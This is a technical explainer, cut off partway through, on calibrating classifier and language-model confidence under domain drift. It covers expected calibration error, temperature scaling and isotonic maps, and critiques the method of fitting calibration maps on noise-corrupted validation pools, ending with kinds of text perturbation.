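# Recalibrating language models on synthetic perturbations to prepare for domain drift

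## Calibrated confidence and what changing inputs do to it

Machine-learning models that choose among answers usually attach a probability to their choice. For example, a language model might pick option C on an exam question with probability 0.85. People use these probabilities to make decisions, such as sending low-confidence X-ray readings to a radiologist or withholding a chatbot's answer below some cut-off. This only works if the probabilities match how often the model is right, and in neural networks they often don't. Post-hoc calibration is a fix that takes little compute. After training, a small function is fitted on held-out labelled examples and used to adjust the model's confidence. If future inputs stop resembling those examples, the adjusted confidence can be far from the model's actual accuracy. One proposed defence is to perturb the held-out examples before fitting the function.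 Researchers developed this defence mostly on image classifiers and small text classifiers, and the evidence for large language models is newer and more limited.

*Raw confidence* means the probability a model gives its own answer before any correction. Confidence is *calibrated* when it agrees with accuracy at every level. Suppose a weather forecaster announces a 70 percent chance of rain on a hundred different days. If it rains on about seventy of them, her forecasts are calibrated at that level. If it rains on only fifty she is overconfident, and if it rains on ninety she is underconfident. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the same condition for a classifier as

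$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct answer and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The probability on the left runs over some particular stream of inputs. So calibration belongs to a model and its inputs together, and the same model can be calibrated on one stream and badly off on another.

### Measuring the gap

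Nobody can check that condition exactly, because any single value of confidence turns up too rarely. The usual substitute, *expected calibration error* (ECE), sorts $n$ answers into $M$ groups of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the $m$-th group, $\text{acc}$ its share of correct answers and $\text{conf}$ its average confidence. With a hundred answers in three groups, the sum goes like this:

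- 50 answers, average confidence 0.95, 42 correct: accuracy 0.84, gap 0.11
- 30 answers, average confidence 0.75, 18 correct: accuracy 0.60, gap 0.15
- 20 answers, average confidence 0.55, 12 correct: accuracy 0.60, gap 0.05
- ECE = 0.50 × 0.11 + 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.05
- ECE = 0.055 + 0.045 + 0.010 = 0.11

The first two groups are overconfident and the last is slightly underconfident, but the absolute value hides the direction. A more serious flaw is that a model could get an ECE of zero by attaching its overall accuracy to every answer, which would give no help in telling good answers from bad ones. Careful studies therefore also report log loss or the Brier score (the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome), which penalise such uninformative numbers.

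### Correcting confidence after training

A *calibration map* is a function, fitted after training, that turns raw confidence into corrected confidence. An engineer fits it on labelled examples called the *validation set*. The most common map, *temperature scaling*, has one adjustable number, $T$, and works in four steps.

1. For each possible answer the network produces a score, which can be any real number. Take four options with scores 4, 2, 1 and 0.
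2. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to each score and dividing by the total. Here that gives 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02, so the raw confidence is 0.83.
3. Temperature scaling divides every score by $T$ before the softmax. With $T = 2$ the scores become 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability drops to 0.58. With $T = 0.5$ it rises to 0.98.
4. The engineer runs the frozen model over the validation set and picks the $T$ with the lowest log loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer.

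Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so an overconfident model ends up with $T$ above 1 and an underconfident one with $T$ below 1. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number does not change their order, so the top option and the accuracy stay the same. The search for $T$ takes only about ten iterations.

Temperature scaling works well for such a crude method. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5 percent to 1.3 percent. The gain was smaller on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts by topic (8.0 to 4.1 percent), and the text models in that paper were tiny by present standards. Guo and colleagues also state that they assume the validation and test data come from the same distribution, and everything above depends on that assumption.

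Other maps adjust confidence more flexibly. *Ensemble temperature scaling* takes a weighted average of the temperature-scaled probabilities, the raw probabilities and a uniform distribution over the options, with fitted weights. It also leaves the top answer unchanged. *Platt scaling*, for yes-or-no questions, multiplies the score by one fitted number and adds another. *Histogram binning* sorts validation answers into bins by confidence and replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. *Isotonic regression* fits a step function that never decreases as confidence rises.

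Applying binning or isotonic regression to each option separately, then choosing the option with the highest result, can change a model's answer. Guo and colleagues found that on ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, histogram binning raised one network's error rate from 22.3 to 48.1 percent, while isotonic regression raised it to 22.9 percent. The answer stays the same if the method adjusts only the confidence in an answer the model has already chosen. The language-model studies below that use binning or Platt scaling apply them this way.

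### Where a language model's confidence comes from

An image classifier gives one score to each label in a fixed list, but a language model scores every token (the word fragments it builds text from) in its vocabulary. Someone therefore has to decide which of those scores count as confidence.

Confidence is easy to define for multiple-choice questions. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, apply the softmax only to the scores of the tokens A, B, C and D, so temperature scaling can be applied unchanged. For free-form answers, one option is to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is correct. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) do this in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, then divide the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

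Researchers can also ask a model to state its confidence as a number. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, ask for a figure between 0 and 1. This works even when the provider hides token probabilities, but the numbers tend to be coarse, and one model in their tests failed to return a readable figure 21 percent of the time.

The remaining source of confidence is agreement between answers. Jin and colleagues sample several answers to one question, group those that mean the same thing, and use each group's share of the samples as the confidence in that answer. This takes several times as much computation, but it may stay better calibrated when inputs change. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.08 for an agreement-based method after a change of language, compared with 0.14 for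 token probabilities.

*Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) cites growing evidence that language models are often well calibrated after pre-training, and that instruction tuning, the later training that makes them usable as assistants, damages this calibration. The paper adds that the damage is hard to fix in practice because people use the models on new tasks that have no labelled validation set.

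### Why a clean map fails when inputs drift

*Drift* is a change in the inputs a model receives after its calibration map was fitted, and a *clean map* is one fitted only on ordinary, unperturbed validation data. A clean map leaves the model overconfident under drift when accuracy falls faster than confidence. Suppose a model gets 85 percent of validation answers right, and $T$ has brought its average confidence to 0.85. When the inputs change, accuracy drops to 60 percent, but the network still produces fairly large scores for the answers it picks, so average corrected confidence falls only to 0.78. Afrin and Shihab prove that calibration error is always at least the difference between accuracy and average confidence, so in this example it is at least 0.18.

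Log loss selects the $T$ at which the average score of the correct answer over the validation set equals the average score that the corrected probabilities predict. Drift lowers the first average, because the model now often scores a wrong answer highest, and lowers the second much less. Refitting would therefore give a larger $T$, but it requires new labels, so the map cannot adjust without them.

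*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 (ten categories) and ImageNet on pictures damaged in 16 ways, such as blur, at five strengths each. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images gave good calibration on clean test images and at mild damage, but ECE rose as the damage grew. It still helped on CIFAR-10, where it lowered the median ECE over all the damaged test sets from 0.127 to 0.049 and the 75th percentile from 0.288 to 0.180. On advertising data with randomly replaced category values, however, it raised median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. Averaging ten separately trained networks worked best overall, but this is rarely practical for large language models.

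Later authors often cite the paper for text as well, but its evidence there is weaker than its reputation suggests. Its text experiment trained a small recurrent network on ten newsgroup topics and then tested it on posts from ten others. Temperature scaling did not noticeably raise the network's uncertainty on the unfamiliar posts. But none of the network's labels was correct for these posts, so the experiment had no accuracy to compare with confidence and could not report ECE.

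Naturally occurring drift can do the same harm as synthetic perturbations. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fits temperatures for chest X-ray classifiers on the CheXpert dataset and applies them to MIMIC-CXR. The classifiers were underconfident on CheXpert, so every fitted $T$ was below 1 (between 0.75 and 0.82 for the two conditions reported). On MIMIC-CXR, these temperatures changed ECE inconsistently but raised confidence in wrong predictions in every case.

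Jin and colleagues ran the most direct test on large language models. They measured ECE on multiple-choice questions for four preference-trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, once using a temperature fitted on a general question-answering collection and once using one fitted on the same kind of questions as the test.

| Model | No correction | $T$ from another domain | $T$ from the same domain |
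|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

The two settings used test samples of different sizes, so the last column is only roughly comparable with the others. Still, the borrowed temperature left two of the four models worse calibrated than no correction, and it gave Mistral-7B about five times the error of a matched temperature. OLMo 2's error was nearly the same with either temperature. This variation is itself a problem, because an engineer without labels from the new domain cannot tell which case applies.

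Afrin and Shihab ran a broader audit of language models acting as judges, which grade another model's answers. They moved calibration maps between eight tasks, including arithmetic, summarisation and code, for 448 transfers across eight small judges. A borrowed temperature cut average ECE from 0.393 to 0.281, but gave a worse Brier score than the raw confidence in 13 percent of transfers. Platt scaling, which has an extra parameter, did so in 34 percent. Judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters, whose raw confidence was already better, did worse on average with a borrowed Platt map than with their raw confidence, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only commercial model in the study. Each task had only 40 items, so the results for individual transfers are noisy, and Afrin and Shihab call the trend with stronger judges suggestive.

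A calibration map fitted on clean data can also make a model underconfident. Fedorova and colleagues fitted histogram binning for Qwen3-8B on PopQA, a set of short-answer questions on which the model is right 21 percent of the time, and applied it to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which it is right 83 percent of the time. The Brier score was 0.439, worse than the 0.233 with no correction and the 0.137 with a map fitted on MMLU itself. Binning had assigned each level of confidence the accuracy it had on PopQA, which was too low for the much easier MMLU. Transfer between similar datasets did little harm. A map fitted on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, scored 0.142 on MMLU. Lowering confidence in advance protects against a fall in accuracy, but it would make calibration worse if the new inputs turned out to be easier.

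The problem may shrink with scale. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work by Wiles and colleagues, who found that larger models and larger pre-training collections tend to improve calibration on unfamiliar inputs. Apart from the single test of Sonnet 4.5, the language-model results above come from models of roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading systems of 2026, so the exact figures may not apply to those systems. The same mechanism could still affect them, because it requires only that accuracy and confidence respond differently to a change of inputs, which can happen in a model of any size.

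The obvious fix is to recalibrate on labels from the new domain. In Afrin and Shihab's audit, a temperature fitted on just sixteen of them lowered the harm rate to 9 percent. They also prove that no procedure can guarantee calibration without such labels. Two domains could have identical inputs and scores, yet the model could be right a quarter of the time in one and three quarters of the time in the other. A method without labels would return the same confidence in both, so it would be off by at least 0.25 in one of them. Any such method therefore has to rely on an assumption about what the drift will do.

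One way to make such an assumption is to corrupt the validation set. Before fitting the map, an engineer edits or damages the held-out inputs but keeps their labels, so that accuracy on them falls roughly as it might after deployment. A map fitted on this data lowers confidence more than one fitted on clean data would, and it does so before the drift occurs.

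## Fitting one calibration map on data corrupted at many strengths

Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (CVPR 2021), developed the best-known method for corrupting a validation set. They add noise to the held-out images at ten strengths, from almost none to enough that the classifier can only guess, and fit a single calibration map on all ten copies. This *pooled fit* uses one map for clean and corrupted data alike. All the experiments use image classifiers, so the paper offers a method for language models but no direct evidence about them.

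### Building the pool

The procedure takes a trained classifier, a labelled validation set and the number of categories $C$. It begins by fixing how accurate the classifier should be on each noisy copy. For ten copies the targets are

$$A_i = \frac{1}{C} + \frac{i-1}{9}\left(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}} - \frac{1}{C}\right), \qquad i = 1, \dots, 10,$$

so they rise in equal steps from chance accuracy to clean accuracy. The engineer then makes one copy per target.

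1. Start with the lowest target and a first guess at the noise variance $\varepsilon$.
2. Add to every pixel of every validation image a random number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and variance $\varepsilon$.
3. Run the classifier on the noisy images and compare its accuracy with the target.
4. Change $\varepsilon$ and repeat until the two agree. The search method, Nelder–Mead, uses only the value of the quantity it minimises and not its slope. That suits accuracy, which moves in small jumps as single answers flip.
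5. Keep the noisy copy with its original labels, and use its variance as the first guess for the next target.
6. After the tenth copy, merge all of them and fit a calibration map on the merged set in the usual way.

For an ImageNet classifier that gets 74.5 percent of clean images right, the ten target accuracies run from 0.1 percent, which is chance with a thousand categories, to 74.5 percent in steps of about 8.3 points. The copy with the highest target has almost no noise, so the ordinary validation set makes up about a tenth of the pool. Average accuracy over the whole pool is 37 percent, half the clean figure.

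Setting severity by its effect on accuracy makes it comparable across models, whereas a given amount of noise may ruin one network and barely disturb another. Each model's accuracy then falls in evenly spaced steps. Accuracy targets also carry over to other kinds of data, because only step 2 is specific to images. For a language model that answers 85 percent of four-option questions correctly, the targets would run from 25 to 85 percent, and the engineer would need a way to damage questions by degrees. Free-form answers have no natural chance level, so the engineer would have to choose the lowest target, probably close to zero.

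The pool changes the map mainly because it contains so many wrong answers. Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, isolated this effect by selecting calibration sets with more or fewer mistakes from uncorrupted ImageNet images. Temperature scaling and a map based on a smooth curve (a spline) both calibrated ordinary test images well when the set had about 0.27 wrong answers per right answer, the same ratio as the original set. They did worse as the ratio moved away from that value. In the example above, the ratio rises from 0.34 on the clean set to 1.68 in the pool, so a good part of the pooled fit's effect on confidence must come from the error rate alone.

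### Does Gaussian noise stand for drift in general?

Each of the $D$ numbers in an image can drift up or down, so there are $2^D$ possible directions of drift, and $D$ is 3,072 even for a small CIFAR-10 photograph. Nobody can sample all of these directions, or know in advance which ones will matter and how far the drift will go, so Tomani and colleagues choose the direction and size at random. They argue that Gaussian noise approximates real drift if that drift is the sum of many small changes to the image, because by the central limit theorem a sum of many independent random effects tends towards a Gaussian distribution.

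This is mathematically loose. Even where the sum of many changes is Gaussian, neighbouring pixels can still change together, and in most real changes they do. Fog lightens whole regions at once, and a rotation moves every pixel in a coordinated way. Independent noise in each pixel removes that coordination, leaving ordinary pixel noise. Choosing the direction at random does not help, because a zero-mean Gaussian is already symmetric.

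Pixel noise also seems unrepresentative of image corruptions in general. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) splits images into coarse patterns (low frequencies) and fine detail (high frequencies). Natural images have most of their content in the coarse patterns, and fog and reduced contrast mostly change those patterns too. Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, so relative to a natural image it mostly damages fine detail. Classifiers trained on images with Gaussian noise became more accurate on noisy and many blurred images but less accurate on fog and low contrast. Training a network on noise with the same frequency profile as fog made it worse on real fog, with accuracy at the thickest setting falling from 74 to 46 percent. Noise can therefore match a corruption's frequency profile and still be a poor substitute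 for it.

These experiments concern training, though, and calibration requires less. A calibration map takes only the network's scores as input, so it will work under fog if answers with a given raw confidence are right about as often in fog as they were in the noisy pool. That could be true even if fog and noise look nothing alike. The central limit theorem has no bearing on whether it is, so the case for Gaussian noise has to rest on experiments.

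### Eleven classifiers, and changes they had not met

Tomani and colleagues tested four networks trained on CIFAR-10 and seven trained on ImageNet. For each network, they fitted five kinds of map twice, once on the clean validation set and once on the pool. The maps were temperature scaling, ensemble temperature scaling, isotonic regression, a version of isotonic regression that cannot change the top answer, and temperature scaling followed by isotonic regression.

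Tomani and colleagues tested the maps on images altered in ways not used for fitting. On CIFAR-10 they used nine geometric changes (rotations, shifts, shears and zooms), each strengthened over ten levels until the classifier did no better than chance or the change could not be made stronger. On ImageNet they used a standard collection of corruptions such as blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. The text gives 19 corruptions, but the appendix lists 18. The list omits Gaussian noise but includes shot, impulse and speckle noise, which are similar to the noise in the pool. For each change, they combined the predictions from all levels to compute one ECE, then averaged over the changes. The table gives the results for two of the maps.

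| Network | Raw | Temperature, clean fit | Temperature, pooled fit | Isotonic, clean fit | Isotonic, pooled fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CIFAR-10* | | | | | |
| VGG19 | 0.323 | 0.158 | 0.053 | 0.176 | 0.049 |
| ResNet50 | 0.202 | 0.176 | 0.083 | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.135 | 0.168 | 0.088 |
| MobileNetv2 | 0.159 | 0.150 | 0.107 | 0.165 | 0.079 |
| *ImageNet* | | | | | |
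| ResNet50 | 0.130 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.142 | 0.037 |
| ResNet152 | 0.129 | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.135 | 0.039 |
| VGG19 | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.093 | 0.122 | 0.029 |
| DenseNet169 | 0.117 | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.133 | 0.045 |
| EfficientNetB7 | 0.092 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 0.132 | 0.049 |
| Xception | 0.205 | 0.068 | 0.060 | 0.130 | 0.101 |
| MobileNetv2 | 0.063 | 0.143 | 0.099 | 0.181 | 0.046 |

The pooled fit helped on all four CIFAR-10 networks. With temperature scaling, it cut VGG19's error from 0.158 to 0.053 and the average error over the four networks from 0.159 to 0.095. On ImageNet, the average error with temperature scaling fell only from 0.075 to 0.062. There, the pooled fit made no difference on ResNet50 and doubled the error on VGG19.

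Tomani and colleagues compared pooled and clean fits for five calibration maps on eleven networks, and the pooled fit did worse in four of the 55 comparisons. All four were on ImageNet: temperature scaling on ResNet50 (narrowly) and on VGG19, ensemble temperature scaling on VGG19 (0.047 to 0.075), and answer-preserving isotonic regression on Xception (0.076 to 0.101). This is still a good record, but the caption of their results table says the approach outperformed the baselines for all architectures. That is true when the best pooled map for each network is compared with the best clean map for the same network, but not map by map. An appendix table lists the same four cases as negative relative improvements, down to −1.044 for VGG19, beside a sentence that describes the approach as beneficial for all algorithms. An engineer who read only the caption would not expect these losses, which include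 the simplest method on a well-known network.

On ImageNet, MobileNetv2 had an ECE of 0.063 with no correction, 0.143 with a temperature fitted on clean data and 0.099 with one fitted on the pooled data, so both temperatures made calibration worse. VGG19 had an ECE of 0.057 with no correction, which was lower than with its pooled temperature. The raw confidence of these two networks was already close to right on average over the tests, and the pooled temperature lowered it too far. One likely reason is that the ImageNet tests are milder than the pool. At the strongest level, test accuracy averages 22 percent over the 18 listed corruptions and is still 57 percent under changed brightness, whereas accuracy in the pool goes down to 0.1 percent.

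Isotonic regression gained far more, but its clean fit on ImageNet averaged 0.139, worse than the 0.113 of raw confidence. A fairer comparison for the pooled isotonic fit (0.049) is the clean temperature (0.075). The pooled fit did better on five of the seven ImageNet networks, practically tied on DenseNet169, and did worse on Xception.

For CIFAR-10, the appendix adds results for Platt scaling, histogram binning and a mixture of the two. The pooled fit lowered the error of histogram binning from at least 0.191 to between 0.086 and 0.101 on every network. It also improved Platt scaling on three networks, but made almost no difference on MobileNetv2 (0.180 and 0.182), where raw confidence had a lower error than either fit.

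### How the choice of test levels favours softer maps

Most of these numbers are averages over drift that runs from none to extreme, and such averages favor lower confidence. Suppose a classifier's accuracy falls evenly over ten test levels, from 0.9 on clean data to 0.1, which is chance. A clean map gives average confidence 0.9 at the mildest level and 0.6 at the worst, while a pooled map gives 0.7 and 0.3. ECE is at least the gap between average confidence and accuracy. At the mildest level that gap is 0 for the clean map and 0.2 for the pooled map, and at the worst level it is 0.5 and 0.2. The comparison between the maps therefore depends heavily on how the levels are weighted.

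- All ten levels merged: average accuracy is 0.50. The clean map has average confidence 0.75, a gap of 0.25, and the pooled map has 0.50, a gap of zero.
- Each level scored separately and the ten gaps averaged: 0.25 for the clean map and 0.11 for the pooled map.
- Only the three mildest levels: 0.06 for the clean map and 0.16 for the pooled map.

Scoring all the corruption levels together hides that the pooled map is underconfident on mildly corrupted inputs and overconfident on severely corrupted ones, because errors of opposite sign cancel when the answers land in the same confidence group. The pooled map still does better when each level is scored separately, because the classifier is wrong most of the time at half of the levels. It does worse only when the test is limited to mild drift. Whether a pooled fit is an improvement therefore depends on how much of the drift after deployment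 will be severe. The test design of Tomani and colleagues in effect assumes that every level, from perfect to useless, is equally likely.

Zou and colleagues fitted temperatures for a ResNet-152 both ways and compared the ECE, in percent, at each of the five strengths in a standard set of corrupted ImageNet images.

| Strength | Raw confidence | Clean temperature | Pooled temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
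| 1 | 6.1 | 2.5 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 2.8 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 3.8 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 12.4 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 7.7 | 4.4 |

The pooled temperature had the lowest error only at the strongest level, and at the two mildest it was worse than leaving confidence alone. Averaged over the five rows, the error was 4.4 percent with the clean temperature and 7.2 percent with the pooled one. Tomani and colleagues, who merged the levels, found 4.3 and 3.7 percent for a network of the same design. The two studies used different copies of the network and slightly different sets of corruptions, so the figures need not match. Still, the clean temperature's error is almost the same in both, while the pooled temperature's error is about twice as large when each level is scored separately, which is what cancellation would produce.

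The first author has since changed practice. In *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023) compute ECE separately for each corruption and strength, then average the results. They also say the earlier method relies on a strong assumption about future drift that may not always hold.

### What log loss and the Brier score add

Tomani and colleagues also report log loss and the Brier score, averaged over the same tests.

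| Network and map | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 VGG19, clean temperature | 0.158 | 1.49 | 0.603 |
| CIFAR-10 VGG19, pooled temperature | 0.053 | 1.37 | 0.565 |
| ImageNet ResNet50, raw confidence | 0.130 | 2.81 | 0.667 |
| ImageNet ResNet50, clean temperature | 0.049 | 2.65 | 0.644 |
| ImageNet ResNet50, pooled temperature | 0.050 | 2.65 | 0.646 |
| ImageNet ResNet50, clean isotonic | 0.142 | 7.97 | 0.692 |
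| ImageNet ResNet50, pooled isotonic | 0.037 | 2.93 | 0.643 |

On CIFAR-10, the pooled temperature improved every measure, and it had the lower log loss on all four networks. On ImageNet, it made almost no difference for ResNet50, and the other networks were similar. It never changed the log loss of temperature scaling by more than 0.06, on values between 2.3 and 3.6, and it made the log loss slightly worse on VGG19.

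Recalibration nearly halved DenseNet169's ECE, from 0.044 to 0.024, but barely changed its log loss (2.35 to 2.34) or Brier score (0.602 to 0.600). The Brier score squares the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a gap of 0.044 adds only about 0.002 to it, and removing most of the gap lowers the score by about that much. Nearly all of the remaining 0.600 comes from the classifier being wrong or unsure on badly corrupted images, which no calibration map can fix.

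The results for isotonic regression are more worrying, because its pooled fit has some of the best ECE values in the study but a worse log loss than raw confidence on ten of the eleven networks. This is probably because isotonic regression works on each category separately and can push a category's probability almost to zero when few validation images at that score belonged to it. If that category later turns out to be correct, the log loss is very large. ECE is unaffected because it is computed only from the chosen answer. The clean fits had much worse log loss (around 7 to 10 on ImageNet), so the noisy pool did help, perhaps because its ten copies fill in more of the range of scores. On ImageNet, a plain temperature fitted on clean data was the safer choice for anyone who uses the probabilities of all the options, not just the top one.

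The appendix also recomputes calibration error with a correction for the upward bias that ECE has in small samples. Tomani and colleagues describe the outcome as a consistent improvement over all baselines, but their table compares the pooled maps only with raw confidence, not with the clean fits. On ImageNet VGG19, three of the five pooled maps have higher error than raw confidence (0.108, 0.087 and 0.079 against 0.064).

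### Noise against named corruptions

Tomani and colleagues also compared Gaussian noise with other corruptions on the CIFAR-10 VGG19 network. They built a second pool from speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation, and tested the maps on the same rotations, shifts and zooms as before. Temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.053 when fitted on the Gaussian pool, 0.102 when fitted on the second pool and 0.158 when fitted on clean data. The order was the same for the other maps. Isotonic regression, for example, had an ECE of 0.049 with the Gaussian pool and 0.127 with the second pool. They conclude that Gaussian noise can yield a validation set representative of generic drift.

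Differences in the strength of the corruptions, rather than their kind, explain the result at least as well. The paper does not report tuning the strength of the named corruptions to accuracy targets, and some of them are mild. On ImageNet, accuracy is still 48 percent at the strongest saturation and 31 percent at the strongest spatter. A pool of these corruptions probably has higher average accuracy than one in which accuracy falls to chance in equal steps, so a map fitted to it would be less soft. Softer maps do better on the geometric tests, where accuracy also falls to chance. Separating the kind of corruption from its strength would require tuning every corruption to the same ten accuracy targets and comparing the results. The experiment also used only one network, so it does not prove that Gaussian noise itself is better. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*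 (2021), which presents a related method that uses a single corruption, reports that the choice of corruption made no significant difference overall.

The study's closest test of natural shift uses ObjectNet, a collection of 50,000 photographs of household objects at odd angles and rotations and against new backgrounds. Of its 313 categories, 113 also occur in ImageNet, and on these the pooled fit lowered the ECE of a ResNet50 for every calibration map. On the other 200 categories, where the network cannot give a correct answer, confidence fell, as it should. Tomani and colleagues give doormats as an example. The network recognised a doormat in an ordinary ImageNet photograph with confidence 0.99 under every map. It mistook an ObjectNet doormat for a handkerchief with raw confidence 0.91, which the clean fit lowered to 0.85 and the pooled fit to 0.45.

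On other natural test sets, the pooled fit generally lowered calibration error when the images were hard and raised it when they were easier. Zou and colleagues used the pooled fit with the spline map for a ResNet-152 and tested it on six variants of ImageNet. The ECE fell from 19.6 to 8.0 percent on sketches, from 13.1 to 2.9 on paintings and other renditions, and from 45.4 to 32.4 on photographs selected for being hard to classify. It rose on three new samples of ordinary photographs gathered to resemble the original test set, from 4.5 to 5.4 percent, from 1.8 to 8.2 and from 1.3 to 9.3. The pattern was much the same with two other networks, and the pooled fit helped in ten of the 18 combinations of network and test set and hurt in eight.

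Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) worry that a map fitted on random edits can generalise only as far as those edits capture the shifts it will later meet. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, they added pictures of surface textures, unrelated to any of their tasks, to the validation sets of classifiers for eight tasks, including animals, mammograms and tissue slides. Temperature scaling on this mixture was the most consistent method under natural shift, though it raised in-domain error on several tasks. They used one texture picture for every ten validation images because this gave a good balance for most maps and datasets. By contrast, nine in ten images in the pool that Tomani and colleagues use carry noise. Roschewitz and colleagues did not test this Gaussian recipe, but if a small share of irrelevant pictures is enough to help, the many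 images too noisy to classify in the Gaussian pool may lower confidence more than most uses require, so the number of copies at each noise level is worth varying.

### Which map to fit on the pool

The maps differ most on in-domain inputs. With a pooled fit, temperature scaling and ensemble temperature scaling had about as much in-domain calibration error on ImageNet as uncorrected confidence, so they lost the benefit of fitting on clean data. Combining temperature scaling with isotonic regression did no better. Isotonic regression alone stayed calibrated in-domain and still improved calibration as the drift grew, and its answer-preserving version did almost as well. Tomani and colleagues suggest that the one parameter of temperature scaling, or the four of the ensemble version, cannot track accuracy from clean images to noise, whereas the step function of isotonic regression can treat high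 and low confidence differently.

Flexibility may not be enough, though. Zou and colleagues' spline map is also flexible, but its ECE on the mildest corruptions rose from 1.8 to 9.6 percent after a pooled fit. On clean ImageNet images, the pooled fit worsened calibration for all three maps they tried. They did not test isotonic regression, so only the original study supports the finding that it avoids this problem.

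A flexible map also needs more data. *Supplementary Material for Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2021) shows that on CIFAR-10, as the validation set grows to 5,000 images, the error of the pooled isotonic fit falls and the classifier's accuracy, which isotonic regression can lower by changing answers, recovers. The loss of accuracy with small sets was about a percentage point at most, since the plot's axis runs only from 85.0 to 86.0 percent, though the paper calls it substantial. It could be larger with a thousand categories instead of ten.

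Tomani and colleagues recommend pooled isotonic regression, alone or after a temperature, for users who have a large validation set, care most about in-domain calibration, and can accept that some answers may change. For users who cannot let answers change, or who worry most about inputs far from the training data, they recommend the pooled answer-preserving isotonic map or the pooled ensemble temperature. The advice to apply a temperature before isotonic regression seems to conflict with their own finding that this combination lost its in-domain calibration, so isotonic regression alone is better supported for the first group.

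## Perturbing text for a language model

The pooled fit needs a corruption whose strength an engineer can raise in tiny steps. This is easy with images, because a pixel is a number and adding 0.01 to it gives another valid pixel. Text has no step that small. The smallest change to a sentence adds, removes or replaces one character, which can turn "not" into "now". An engineer could add Gaussian noise to the vectors that a language model converts its tokens into, but no text would produce those vectors, and a service that accepts only text could not receive them.

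Text perturbations can be strengthened gradually by raising the editing rate, which is the share of characters or words edited. A model may still answer a particular question correctly after three typos, or get it wrong after one, but its accuracy over a thousand questions falls fairly smoothly as the rate rises. Another difficulty is that edits can change a text's meaning. Light noise on a photograph of a dog doesn't change the correct label, but deleting one word from a question can change the correct answer.

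### Kinds of edit, and whether the answer survives

The table shows seven kinds of edit to the question "Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?", whose answer is nitrogen.

| Edit | Example | How the answer can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Character swaps and keyboard typos | Which gas makrs up most of teh Earth's atmosphere? | The typo hits a number, a symbol or a short word such as "not" |
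| Word replacement and deletion | Which gas forms most of Earth's atmosphere? | "Least" replaces "most", or "except" disappears |
| Case and punctuation | which gas makes up most of the earths atmosphere | "Co" (cobalt) becomes "CO" (carbon monoxide), or "1.5" becomes "15" |
| Truncation | Which gas makes up | The missing half held the information that fixed the answer |
| Paraphrase | What is the most abundant gas in the air? | The rewriter drops or adds a condition |
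| Distracting passage | The museum opens at nine on weekdays. Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere? | The passage contradicts or changes the question |
| Prompt format | The same question with its options in a new order | The answer key still points to the old letter |

Typos are the easiest edit to automate. In *Noisy Text Data*, Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020) replaced a fixed percentage of characters, chosen at random, with neighbours on the keyboard, so "d" could become "e", "s", "x", "c", "f" or "r". They made nine noisy copies of each dataset, with 2.5 to 22.5 percent of characters changed. BERT, an early language model that reads text but does not write it, scored 0.93 at sorting clean film reviews into positive and negative, 0.62 with 10 percent of characters changed and 0.51 with 15 percent. The researchers added noise to both the training and test text, so these figures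 do not show how a model trained on clean text would perform on noisy text.

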